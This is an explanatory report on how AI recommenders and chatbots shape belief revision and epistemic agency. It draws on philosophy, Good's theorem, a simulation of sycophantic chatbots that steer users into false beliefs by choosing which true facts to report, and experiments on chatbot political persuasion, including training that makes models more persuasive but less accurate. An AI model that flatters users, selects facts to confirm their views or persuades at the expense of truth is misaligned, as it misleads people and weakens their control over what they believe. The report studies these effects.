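# How AI systems steer belief revision and weaken epistemic agency while giving people more information

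## What is epistemic agency, and why might AI weaken it?

Epistemic agency is the control a person has over forming, keeping and revising their own beliefs in response to reasons. Philosophers debated it for decades with little attention to technology, but that has changed because much of what people read, watch and ask about now reaches them through artificial intelligence (AI), mostly through recommender systems and chatbots. Recommender systems select and order posts, videos or search results for each user, while chatbots write answers to questions in ordinary language. Both give people more information than they had before, but they also choose, order or phrase that information, which gives them some influence over what people come to believe. This report calls any such systematic influence "steering", whether or not anyone intends it.

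The philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh (2025) warns in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI offers people more information but risks shaping how they form and revise their beliefs in ways that diminish their control. Whether people's beliefs change, whether those beliefs become less accurate, and whether people lose control over them are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol gains a new belief, probably a more accurate one, and loses little if any control over what they believe.

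### Belief, credence and revision

To believe something is to take it to be true. Beliefs vary in strength, called credence, which is a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 with a credence of 1 and that it will rain tomorrow with a credence of 0.85. Belief revision is changing what one believes, or how strongly, in response to new information.

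How far should a credence move? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of meeting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting it if the claim is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her town will close its library, which is odds of 1 to 4. The local paper then reports that the council has asked for a valuation of the building. She estimates that there was a 60% chance of such a report if the library is going to close and a 10% chance if it is not, so the ratio is 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which raises her credence from 0.2 to 0.6. Her two estimates depend on how the report reached her, and she may know very little about that. If her feed would have shown her bad news about libraries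 whatever the council was doing, the ratio is close to 1 and her credence should barely change.

### Why control over belief is puzzling

One objection to defining epistemic agency as control is that people cannot believe things at will. In 1988 the philosopher William Alston asked his readers to start believing immediately that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain, with an imagined reward of $500,000,000 as a motive. He was sure that he could not do it and doubted that anyone could.

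Alston also sorted control by how directly it works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows his scheme. In the most direct kind, a person can do something just by deciding to, such as picturing a pink elephant. Turning on a light also takes a single act, but it depends on the wiring. Getting fit for a marathon takes months of scattered effort. Mere influence is the weakest kind, as when someone spends more time with relatives whose politics differ from hers and finds that her own have shifted without her planning it. Hardly anyone denies that people have this kind of influence over their beliefs, and sometimes slightly more control. The long dispute is about whether people can believe something just by deciding to.

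Alston thinks human psychology prevents people from believing at will, while others think the concept of belief rules it out. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that belief aims at truth, so a person who knowingly gave himself a belief regardless of its truth could not go on regarding it as a belief. Jonathan Bennett showed a gap in this argument by imagining a people, the Credamites, who can now and then will themselves into a belief and who immediately forget having done so, which lets them go on regarding it as a belief. Pamela Hieronymi's version of the argument does not depend on memory. She separates reasons for thinking a claim is true from reasons the belief would be good to have. An offer of half a billion dollars to believe that Britain still governs America is a reason of the second kind, but it has no bearing on whether Britain does.

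Defenders of voluntary belief have narrowed their claim to cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Carl Ginet describes a driver, fifty miles into a trip, who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber describes someone walking towards a road sign that is a blur from far off but plainly reads "Exit 15" from two feet away. Roeber argues that at some point in between, the evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, and the walker can choose. Alston replied to such cases that the person may only be adopting a claim as a basis for action, which is different from believing it. Even if Roeber is right, his argument allows for choice only in a narrow range of cases. A theory of epistemic agency that covered only those cases would explain little about belief in religion, politics or medicine, where people mostly feel that the evidence has already settled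 things for them.

On a more promising account, control over a belief depends on whether the belief responds to reasons rather than on whether the person chose it. Kearl, in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism*, compares two people who each draw 99 black balls from an urn of 100. Tia becomes confident that the last ball is black because she takes the first 99 as evidence about it. Ham becomes equally confident because someone hits him on the head with a hammer. Tia didn't decide to believe that the last ball is black, but only her belief is under her control in any sense worth having, because it would have been different had the balls been different.

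In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion draws a distinction that is important for AI, between the capacity to respond to evidence and the ability to do so here and now. A concert pianist under water keeps her capacity to play but temporarily loses the ability. In the same way, Simion argues, people who form beliefs in surroundings full of misinformation can lose the ability to know things even though their minds are working properly. On this view, something can weaken a person's epistemic agency by obstructing it, without damaging her reasoning.

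The remaining account places control in how people conduct inquiry. Olson (2015), in *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, holds that people have agency over how they form beliefs, and only indirectly over which beliefs they end up with. His example is Campbell, who wants to hold his own among scotch drinkers. Campbell reads tasting notes, learns the vocabulary and pays attention to what he tastes. Over time he forms detailed beliefs about a scotch's age, region and cask, whereas before he could only tell scotch from rye. He never chooses any of these beliefs. The process can also be quick. Sophie, a philosophy student, overhears an older student say "ad hoc" for "ad hominem", assumes the usage is correct and repeats it, and a friend corrects her. She resolves to give less weight to stray remarks, and does so from then on.

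### Kornblith's doubt, and the notion that survives it

Hilary Kornblith rejects the idea of epistemic agency. In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, he called it "nothing more than a bit of mythology" (quoted in Kearl). As Olson reconstructs the argument, people feel like agents when they deliberate because they seem to be making up their minds. But the step that forms a belief is mechanical, works the same way whether or not they deliberated first, and is outside their control. Kornblith compares this to an airport guard who can choose where to wave a screening wand but can't choose whether it beeps, since that depends on whether there is metal.

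Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, also reviews psychological research on what happens when people examine their own beliefs. Short-term memory holds only a few items at once, and evidence for a belief comes to mind more readily than evidence against it, so reflection tends to leave people more confident but no more accurate. In experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness, people choose between, for example, strawberry and grape jam, and experimenters then ask some of those who picked strawberry why they preferred the grape. Few notice the switch, and the rest sincerely explain a choice they never made. Their explanations are as detailed and cogent as those of people explaining real choices. Kornblith grants that reflection has some worth, but he argues that philosophers and common sense have both vastly overrated it, and that deliberation gives people a false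 picture of how their own minds work.

Kornblith's argument seriously harms the idea that a person takes charge of her beliefs by introspecting on them, but it does much less harm to other accounts of epistemic agency. Olson replies that Kornblith assumes agency must mean direct control over the belief-forming step and gives no positive reason for the assumption. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, points out that Kornblith himself accepts that justified belief requires sensitivity to reasons and denies only that it requires thinking about them as reasons. Ambardekar (2024) notes that Kornblith measures the worth of reflection by reliability alone. Someone who cares about control as well as accuracy need not accept that standard.

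On a modest definition, a person has epistemic agency over a belief to the extent that the belief would change if she met good reasons against it, and that she can direct the inquiry that would bring her those reasons, by choosing what she reads, whom she asks and when she checks. This agency comes in degrees and requires no act of will. In the wand example, the guard does not control the beep, but he controls where the wand goes. If someone else moved his arm, he would lose that control, even if the wand still detected metal reliably. The thesis *Against Epistemic Agency* is more sceptical than Kornblith and also rejects responsiveness to reasons as an explanation of any distinctly epistemic agency. The modest definition is compatible with that view because it relies mostly on ordinary agency, exercised in reading, asking and checking.

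Kornblith's evidence still bears on how to study AI's influence. If people confidently explain choices they did not make, a person's report that she made up her own mind is weak evidence that she did. Asking participants whether they felt influenced therefore cannot settle whether AI influenced them.

### How influence enters without anyone intending it

A recommender system first makes a fast pass that cuts millions of items to perhaps a few hundred, using clues such as whom the user follows and what similar users have watched. A larger model then estimates the probability that this user will click on each remaining item, like it, comment on it or watch it to the end. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and ranks the items by their totals. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A careful article with an 8% chance of a like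 and a 0.5% chance of a comment scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. An angry post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it ranks higher. Companies add other terms and filters, for instance against spam, but the basic score does not measure whether a post is true. The user's response becomes training data, so if people comment on posts that enrage them and spend longer on posts they agree with, the system will show them more of both. This can happen without any engineer having a view on the subject or wanting users to believe the posts.

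A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. This makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant, so developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds of trial and error, towards answers that score highly. They now also use other signals, such as automatic checks on mathematics and code, or ratings by AI models that follow written principles. But questions about immigration or a quarrel with one's sister have no answer key, so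 people's approval counts for a great deal. Raters can quickly see whether an answer is clear, confident and congenial, but checking whether it is true can take hours. Even a slight preference for agreeable answers, repeated across many thousands of comparisons, pushes the chatbot towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate what its user says, even if nobody intends this.

In the wand analogy, a feed takes over some of the pointing, as does a chatbot when it chooses which considerations to mention. The person's own mechanism may still work as well as before.

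### Claire

Coeckelbergh develops his argument using Claire, a character borrowed from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people like her are superior to others. Later she learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Bondy asked whether she can now give up the belief, or at least stop relying on it when she decides how to treat people. Coeckelbergh adds AI to her surroundings and describes at least three ways it could make the belief harder to revise.

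One way AI might weaken epistemic agency is through direct manipulation. Someone who wants to keep racist beliefs alive might use AI to profile people on social media and target Claire with propaganda. The manipulator may also spread so many falsehoods that she can no longer tell what to trust, which weakens her control over her beliefs even if she doesn't believe any particular lie. What makes an influence manipulative is disputed, but here it is enough that someone intends to keep her belief from changing.

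Epistemic agency may also weaken without anyone intending it, as Coeckelbergh's discussion of two terms from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests. An epistemic bubble is a social setting in which relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. An echo chamber is one whose members have come to distrust outside voices because people inside it have worked to discredit them. If Claire's feed shows her more of the posts she lingers on, she may end up in a bubble that no one built on purpose, comfortable and with little occasion to rethink her beliefs. If her online companions have also taught her that scientists and journalists lie about race, she may hear outside voices and dismiss them. A wider range of sources may help someone in a bubble, but Coeckelbergh concedes that it may not work for people in echo chambers.

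Finally, AI may weaken epistemic agency through the kind of knowledge it supplies. Machine learning finds correlations, and Coeckelbergh fears that statistical knowledge will become the default at the expense of causal knowledge. Claire looks for facts and finds a correlation between skin colour and success in her society. The correlation may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists. A history of discrimination would produce the same correlation, but because it also fits the belief in racial superiority she was brought up with, she is tempted to keep that belief. Such figures existed before AI, but Coeckelbergh's point is that people now find them first and with little effort.

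Coeckelbergh is careful to say that Claire remains free to reflect, look into the evidence and change her mind. The effect resembles what behavioural economists call a nudge, an arrangement that gently pushes people towards one option while leaving the others open, as when a supermarket puts the organic vegetables by the door. Claire's surroundings push her towards keeping her racist belief. Revising it takes work, and "keeping the belief is the cheaper option". This fits the modest notion of agency well, because a person whose inquiry is constantly made harder has less control over where it ends, even if no conclusion is ruled out. Coeckelbergh also connects the case with Claire's sense of who she is and with injustice in who gets to know things, but the argument about effort doesn't depend on either.

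Coeckelbergh's argument is conceptual and Claire is a thought experiment, so the size of any effect on epistemic agency has yet to be measured. AI manipulation seriously threatens her only if messages produced or targeted by AI persuade people more than the leaflets and radio hosts of her youth did. Bubbles threaten her only if feeds narrow what people see and that narrowing affects what they believe, and the first could easily happen without the second. His argument about statistics looks the weakest of the three. It fits dashboards and search results better than chatbots, which can describe discriminatory hiring as readily as they can quote an income gap. A sycophantic chatbot could also agree with whatever Claire already thinks, a danger he doesn't list. He comes closer to it when he discusses what Michael Lynch has called "Google-knowing", the habit of taking a quick answer and looking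 no further.

Hanna Gunn and Lynch, whose 2021 essay on the internet and epistemic agency Coeckelbergh summarises, argue that the internet expands epistemic agency in some ways by making information more widely available. In other ways it makes responsible belief harder: personalised results differ from one reader to the next, strangers' testimony is difficult to judge, online life sorts people into in-groups and out-groups, and there is sometimes too much information to take in. Claire's case shows both effects. Coeckelbergh notes that the wish to revise a belief may itself come from contradictory information found online. Without the internet, Claire might never have thought of revising her belief, and so might never have faced the difficulty of doing so.

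Claire's case is persuasive but slightly misleading because her belief is false and vile, and she wants to be rid of it. Anything that keeps it in place therefore harms both her accuracy and her control. If Claire were instead content with her racism, a chatbot might talk her out of it over a few weeks by flattering her and leaving out every consideration that might have slowed her down. Her beliefs would then be more accurate, but it is much less clear whether she would have had any more control over losing the racist belief than she had over acquiring it.

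## How can more true information lead to worse beliefs?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the average value of her possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's proof needs several assumptions, and one of them often fails when a machine picks the facts. A chatbot could therefore tell people more true things and still leave them with worse beliefs, despite Good's result.

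### Good's theorem and what it assumes

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet on a horse at even odds. Suppose a woman gives the horse a 40% chance of winning. She would lose 20 cents on average by betting, so she doesn't bet. Then someone offers her a free tip. She thinks he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70% chance if he predicts a win and a 10% chance if he predicts a loss. If she listens, she will bet only when he predicts a win, and she will then expect to gain 40 cents. That happens half the time, so the tip is worth 20 cents to her in advance. This is only an average, and she may still lose her dollar, because she gives the horse a 30% chance of losing even when he predicts a win.

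The general proof has the same shape. Without the information she has to choose one act for every case, and with it she can choose the best act for each:

average, over the findings, of the best act's value ≥ the best single act's average value over the findings

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set one tax regime for the whole United States or a separate one for each state. The government can't do worse by setting them separately, because it could always choose the same regime for every state.

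Good's theorem assumes that getting the information takes no time, attention or money. Getting it must also not change what the options are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. The theorem also assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and have credences that are single numbers. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result doesn't carry over to people with imprecise credences.

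She also has to know what she has learned, which is harder than it sounds. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. From a glance, you can tell the hand's position to within one step either way. You can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if you win. If the hand is at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. If the hand is at 52, you bet on odd and lose for the same reason. Everything you learn from the glance is true, yet you would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this, but Das also argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that rational inquiry can be biased in ways that make free evidence not worth having.

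With chatbots and feeds, the more ordinary problem is that a person can misjudge how the source chooses what to tell her. She learns that the source chose to tell her something, and the value of knowing that depends on how it chooses. Suppose a bookmaker pays the tipster to predict a win every time. If she knows this, she ignores him and loses nothing. If she takes him for the honest tipster, she bets every time and loses 20 cents on average, though she had expected the tip to gain her 20 cents. She calculated correctly, but Good's guarantee is about what she expects given her own picture of the source, and her picture is wrong. The tipster needn't lie to mislead her, since he could tell her only about the races the horse won. Ahmed and Salow credit Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that the theorem fails for people who take signals at face value.

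### A chatbot that states only facts

Prompted by reports of people who came to hold outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with chatbots, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this problem as a conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the model, they are safe. Each round, she first voices a view chosen at random in proportion to her credence, so at 70% confidence in safety she says vaccines are safe 70% of the time. The bot then privately looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact independently has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. The bot picks something to report, the user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts.

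An impartial bot picks one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic bot picks the response that will most raise the user's confidence in the view she has just voiced. Chandra and colleagues let one sycophantic version make things up and restrict the other, the factual sycophant, to choosing between the two true facts. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the bot behaves sycophantically, and they cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. Neither version favors a fixed conclusion, and neither has access to the right answer.

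Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and the factual sycophant is sycophantic in every round. It has a fact that supports her view unless both of its facts point towards safety, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So it gives her a fact supporting her false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot.

A naive user thinks the bot is impartial. A fact that suggests danger is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so she multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5 each time she hears one and divides them by 1.5 each time she hears a fact that suggests safety. Because she hears facts that suggest danger 64% of the time, her odds on the falsehood grow by about 12% a round for as long as she keeps voicing it. If she starts at 50%, she is more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard twelve more facts suggesting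 danger than suggesting safety.

What the user says matters as much as what the bot does. When she says vaccines are safe, the sycophantic bot can support her 84% of the time, because true facts favour the truth. She tends to drift towards the truth if her credence in safety is above about 29%, and towards the falsehood if it is lower. An early surplus of three misleading facts is enough to take her from 50% to below that threshold. In this model, about 15% of naive users who talk to the sycophantic bot for as long as they like will at some point become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with under 1% of those who talk to an impartial bot.

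Now suppose she knows that the bot supports her whenever it can. She can then consider how probable its support was on each hypothesis. If vaccines were dangerous, the bot would have found a fact on her side 84% of the time, and if they are safe, 64% of the time. Support therefore multiplies her odds on danger by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. When the bot contradicts her, she can tell that both of its facts went against her, which is 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 times as likely if vaccines are safe. Contradiction is rarer than support but shifts her odds much more, and her odds on the falsehood shrink by about 11% a round, compared with 8% with an impartial bot. The sycophantic bot is more informative to someone who knows how it works, because its choice reveals something about both facts.

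The facts and Bayes' rule are the same in both cases, and the naive user still responds to every fact in the right direction. But epistemic agency involves more than responsiveness to reasons, and she has lost some of it because the bot now chooses which reasons reach her without her knowing.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 points. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. Besides the naive user, they simulated an informed one, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then revises her estimate during the conversation. The comparisons below use a bot that is always impartial as the baseline, and "above" means significantly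 above.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that can invent facts | Above the impartial bot from a sycophancy rate of 10%; half of all conversations spiral at 100% | Above it at rates from 10% to 50%; spirals become rarer from 60% |
| Factual sycophant | Fewer spirals, but still above from 10% and rising | Above from 20% and rising |

The figure is one half because a bot that always flatters and can invent its evidence gives the user no information about vaccines, so she ends up certain of whichever view she happened to voice first. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of what the user has said. Naive users spiralled with that bot too, but significantly less often at every rate.

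An informed user recognizes when an AI system is constantly flattering her and stops listening to it. Her belief about vaccines then stays near 50%, so she avoids a delusion but learns nothing about them.

### How much of the danger comes from misjudging the bot?

The paper's title suggests that rationality is no protection, but the naive user is an ideal Bayesian only in her arithmetic. She assigns zero probability to the possibility that the bot flatters her, so no amount of flattery can convince her that it does. A user who correctly understands the bot is much safer, and one can work out how much safer without running simulations.

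Suppose there are many conversations, with vaccines safe in half of them and dangerous in the other half. If the user's picture of the bot is right, her confidence is calibrated, so when she reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Even if she reached that confidence in every conversation where vaccines are dangerous, there could be at most one mistaken case for every 99 correct ones. So when vaccines are safe, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure that they are dangerous is at most 1/99, or about 1%. This limit holds however the bot selects or invents information, and however long she talks to it. But it depends on her initial confidence. If she starts out 90% confident in the falsehood, her odds are 9 to 1, and the limit rises to 9/99, or about 9%.

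The limit doesn't fully protect the informed user, because she is unsure of the sycophancy rate. It applies to her average over all the rates she considers possible, so she can do worse at a particular rate. In the simulations she did not do much worse. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the charts for informed users run only to 1.5%, while those for naive users run to 60%. With 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is statistically significant. Nearly all of the danger in this model therefore comes from being wrong about the bot, and a little from being unsure about it. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is true, but they chose the model's parameters somewhat arbitrarily, so its rates are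 not estimates for real users.

The researchers found that informed users spiralled more often with the factual sycophant than with the bot that can lie. They suspect that flattery is harder to detect when all the facts are true, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a user now says in every round that vaccines are dangerous, and a factual sycophant flatters her in five rounds out of six. It will support her 60% of the time. An impartial bot would also support her 60% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous. As long as she keeps saying the same thing, she can't tell whether she is right and the bot is honest or she is wrong and the bot is flattering her. A bot that invents facts and flatters her equally often would support her 90% of the time, far more often than an honest source would in this model.

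She can break the tie by arguing the other side. The sycophantic bot would then support her 80% of the time, while an honest bot in a world where vaccines are dangerous would do so only 40% of the time. But she has to think of changing how she conducts the inquiry.

The evidence is mixed on whether real people are more like the naive user or the informed one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Their proposed explanation is a simple model in which people expect the slant and correct for it, at least on average, so its size makes no difference. In this model, the chatbot misleads only people who are naive about the slant or who meet more flattery than they are used to. In *A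 Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), however, a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

Companies may also have a reason to keep users from understanding the bot clearly. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theory in which a user doesn't know how good a model is and judges it by its answers, some of which she checks. The company wants her to believe that the model is as precise as advertised. Truthful reporting is then never the company's best policy, whichever answers she tends to check, but her checking habits determine the direction in which the answers are distorted. If she checks surprising answers, a model advertised as nearly perfect will shift almost all of its answers towards what she already thinks. This result concerns incentives in a stylised market and isn't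 evidence that any company does this, but it suggests that users can't count on learning the bot's rule for answering just by using it for long enough.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in a well-known economic model. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can benefit from steering a rational person who knows exactly what he is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to be right and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, whom to subpoena and which tests to run, but he must report the results honestly.

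If the prosecutor investigates everything, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, which out of 100 defendants is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, her credence in guilt is exactly 50%, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and she makes no mistake in reasoning.

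Good's theorem still holds here, but only just. Without evidence, the judge wrongly acquitted 30 guilty defendants in every 100. Now she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones. By her own measure she is no better or worse off, and the prosecutor has gained the whole benefit of the investigation. Her average credence also stays at 30%, since she assigns 60 defendants a 50% chance of guilt and the other 40 no chance. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this fixed average is the only limit Bayes' rule places on persuasion. A persuader can produce any distribution of credences in a rational person, as long as their average equals the person's starting credence.

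The comparison suggests that informed people are at less risk of being deluded than of being nudged just past the level of confidence at which they act. If the judge insisted on 99% confidence, the prosecutor could add fewer than one innocent defendant to the 30 guilty ones in every 100. His method works because she convicts at 50%, and people make many of their decisions, such as what to buy or how to vote, on confidence not far above that. The example also shows that people can lose control over what they learn without becoming less accurate. The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but someone with his own interests now decides what she finds out.

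### Do real chatbots select facts this way?

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested a case close to the factual sycophant, but with the slant serving an institution rather than the user's opinion. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once in a role with an objective, such as raising enrolment at a university. The models hardly ever dropped the unwelcome facts. GPT-5.4 showed no change in which facts it included, and the worst model, a small version of Llama 3.1, tilted its selection by the equivalent of about one fact in eleven summaries. But the models put the favourable facts earlier, and all of them shifted their wording towards the objective, for example by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900".

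Outright omission was rare here, although it is the only mechanism in Chandra and colleagues' model. Framing, which that model leaves out, was common. I would not rely too heavily on the finding that omission was rare.

A chatbot in open conversation can select from everything it has learned, which is far more than a model given only six facts has to choose from.

A chatbot that sets out to mislead real people can also do so with true statements. In one experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot told to say only true things argued for a conspiracy theory and still raised belief in it by 4.55 points, roughly a third of the increase without that restriction. Under the same restriction, a chatbot arguing against the theory lowered belief by about 11 points. There is a similar asymmetry in the model, where a bot limited to facts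 can support a user 84% of the time when she is right and 64% of the time when she is wrong.

### Correlations without causes

A single accurate statistic can mislead without any flattery, which is what Coeckelbergh fears for Claire, the woman trying to shed the racist belief she grew up with. Suppose she learns that 60% of people in group A succeed, by some measure such as holding a well-paid job, and 40% of people in group B. Suppose also that 80% of group A finished school and only 40% of group B did, and that in both groups 70% of those who finished school succeed and 20% of those who did not. These figures produce the gap exactly:

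Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Group B: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

Among people with the same schooling, groups A and B succeed at the same rate. If group B finished school at group A's rate, and schooling helped the additional graduates as much as it helps current ones, 60% of group B would succeed too.

If Claire makes an error, it is about the likelihood ratio. Natural superiority and unequal schooling would both produce the gap, so the figures of 60 and 40 alone have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change her view of which explanation is right. They seem to support superiority only if she forgets about unequal schooling and compares superiority with the idea that the groups don't differ in any way. The figures broken down by schooling do help her choose between the two explanations, because natural superiority would lead her to expect a gap among people who finished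 school, and there isn't one. They don't explain why fewer people in group B finished school. For that she would need to know about school funding, admissions and the history of both.

Coeckelbergh cites no data showing that AI makes the bare figure the default. The limited evidence on chatbots mostly points the other way. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus repeatedly attributed disparities between groups to history and institutions without being prompted to. Claire needs that explanation, but the evidence comes from interviews with a few models and doesn't show how often ordinary users receive it.

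Other tests found that language models were too ready to claim causation. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested whether models would turn correlations into causal claims when writing news headlines for scientific abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models data in which an outcome was just as common without the supposed cause as with it, and the models often inferred a causal link anyway. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But a chatbot with this fault could harm Claire in a way Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss, by giving her a false cause along with the true correlation.

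None of this work measures whether people now see more bare statistics than they did before AI. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people learn about such gaps from chatbots, search results, and the newspapers and textbooks they used earlier.

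## How far can a chatbot change minds when it tries?

How much a manipulator could do to Claire with AI depends on how well chatbots persuade. Since 2024, researchers have run large randomised experiments in which they instruct a chatbot to argue for a position and measure how far people move towards it. Strictly, persuading someone means changing her mind by giving reasons she can inspect and reject. These researchers count any movement towards the chatbot's position as persuasion, so their figures don't separate people who weighed the arguments from people who gave way.

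### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their rating. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to win them over to a particular side, while a control group had no such conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The researchers randomly assigned which model a person talked to and how it argued, so they could also compare models and styles of argument.

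The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by 9.4 points. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them 3.6 points further. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### What made the models more persuasive

In these experiments, larger models and models with personal information about people were more persuasive, but the models' later training and instructions could make more difference. People who worry about AI propaganda often focus on the first two factors, picturing an enormous model that knows everything about each voter.

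Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. On that trend, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the best models of early 2025 would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe they are the same size. The difference came from post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves.

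In their own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will change the reader's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two openly available models achieved without it. The smaller model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the largest model or the cooperation of the company that makes it. The same method added only 0.6 points to models that companies had already post-trained heavily.

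Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written explanation, and in later studies also their age, party, ideology and other details. The result weakens Coeckelbergh's scenario of a manipulator who profiles Claire to target her, at least where the manipulator uses a chatbot. The experiment measured the benefit of knowing about people in advance, which may be small because a chatbot without a profile can soon learn much of the same information from the conversation and adapt to it.

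The instructions given to the models mattered more. Each model received one of eight prompts, the most basic of which told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values, or draw out their views at length before arguing, a method campaigners call deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points under the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, though they may work better for human campaigners, whose sympathy is easier to believe.

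### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. A claim counts whether or not it is true. Across the eight prompts they compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it compares only eight prompts, and the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. It may not reflect the effect of the claims alone, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone. Other results do link more claims to more persuasion. The reward model increased the number of claims most where it increased persuasion most, and across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation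 in how far people's views moved.

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the share was lower under the information prompt. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, it was 62% under that prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

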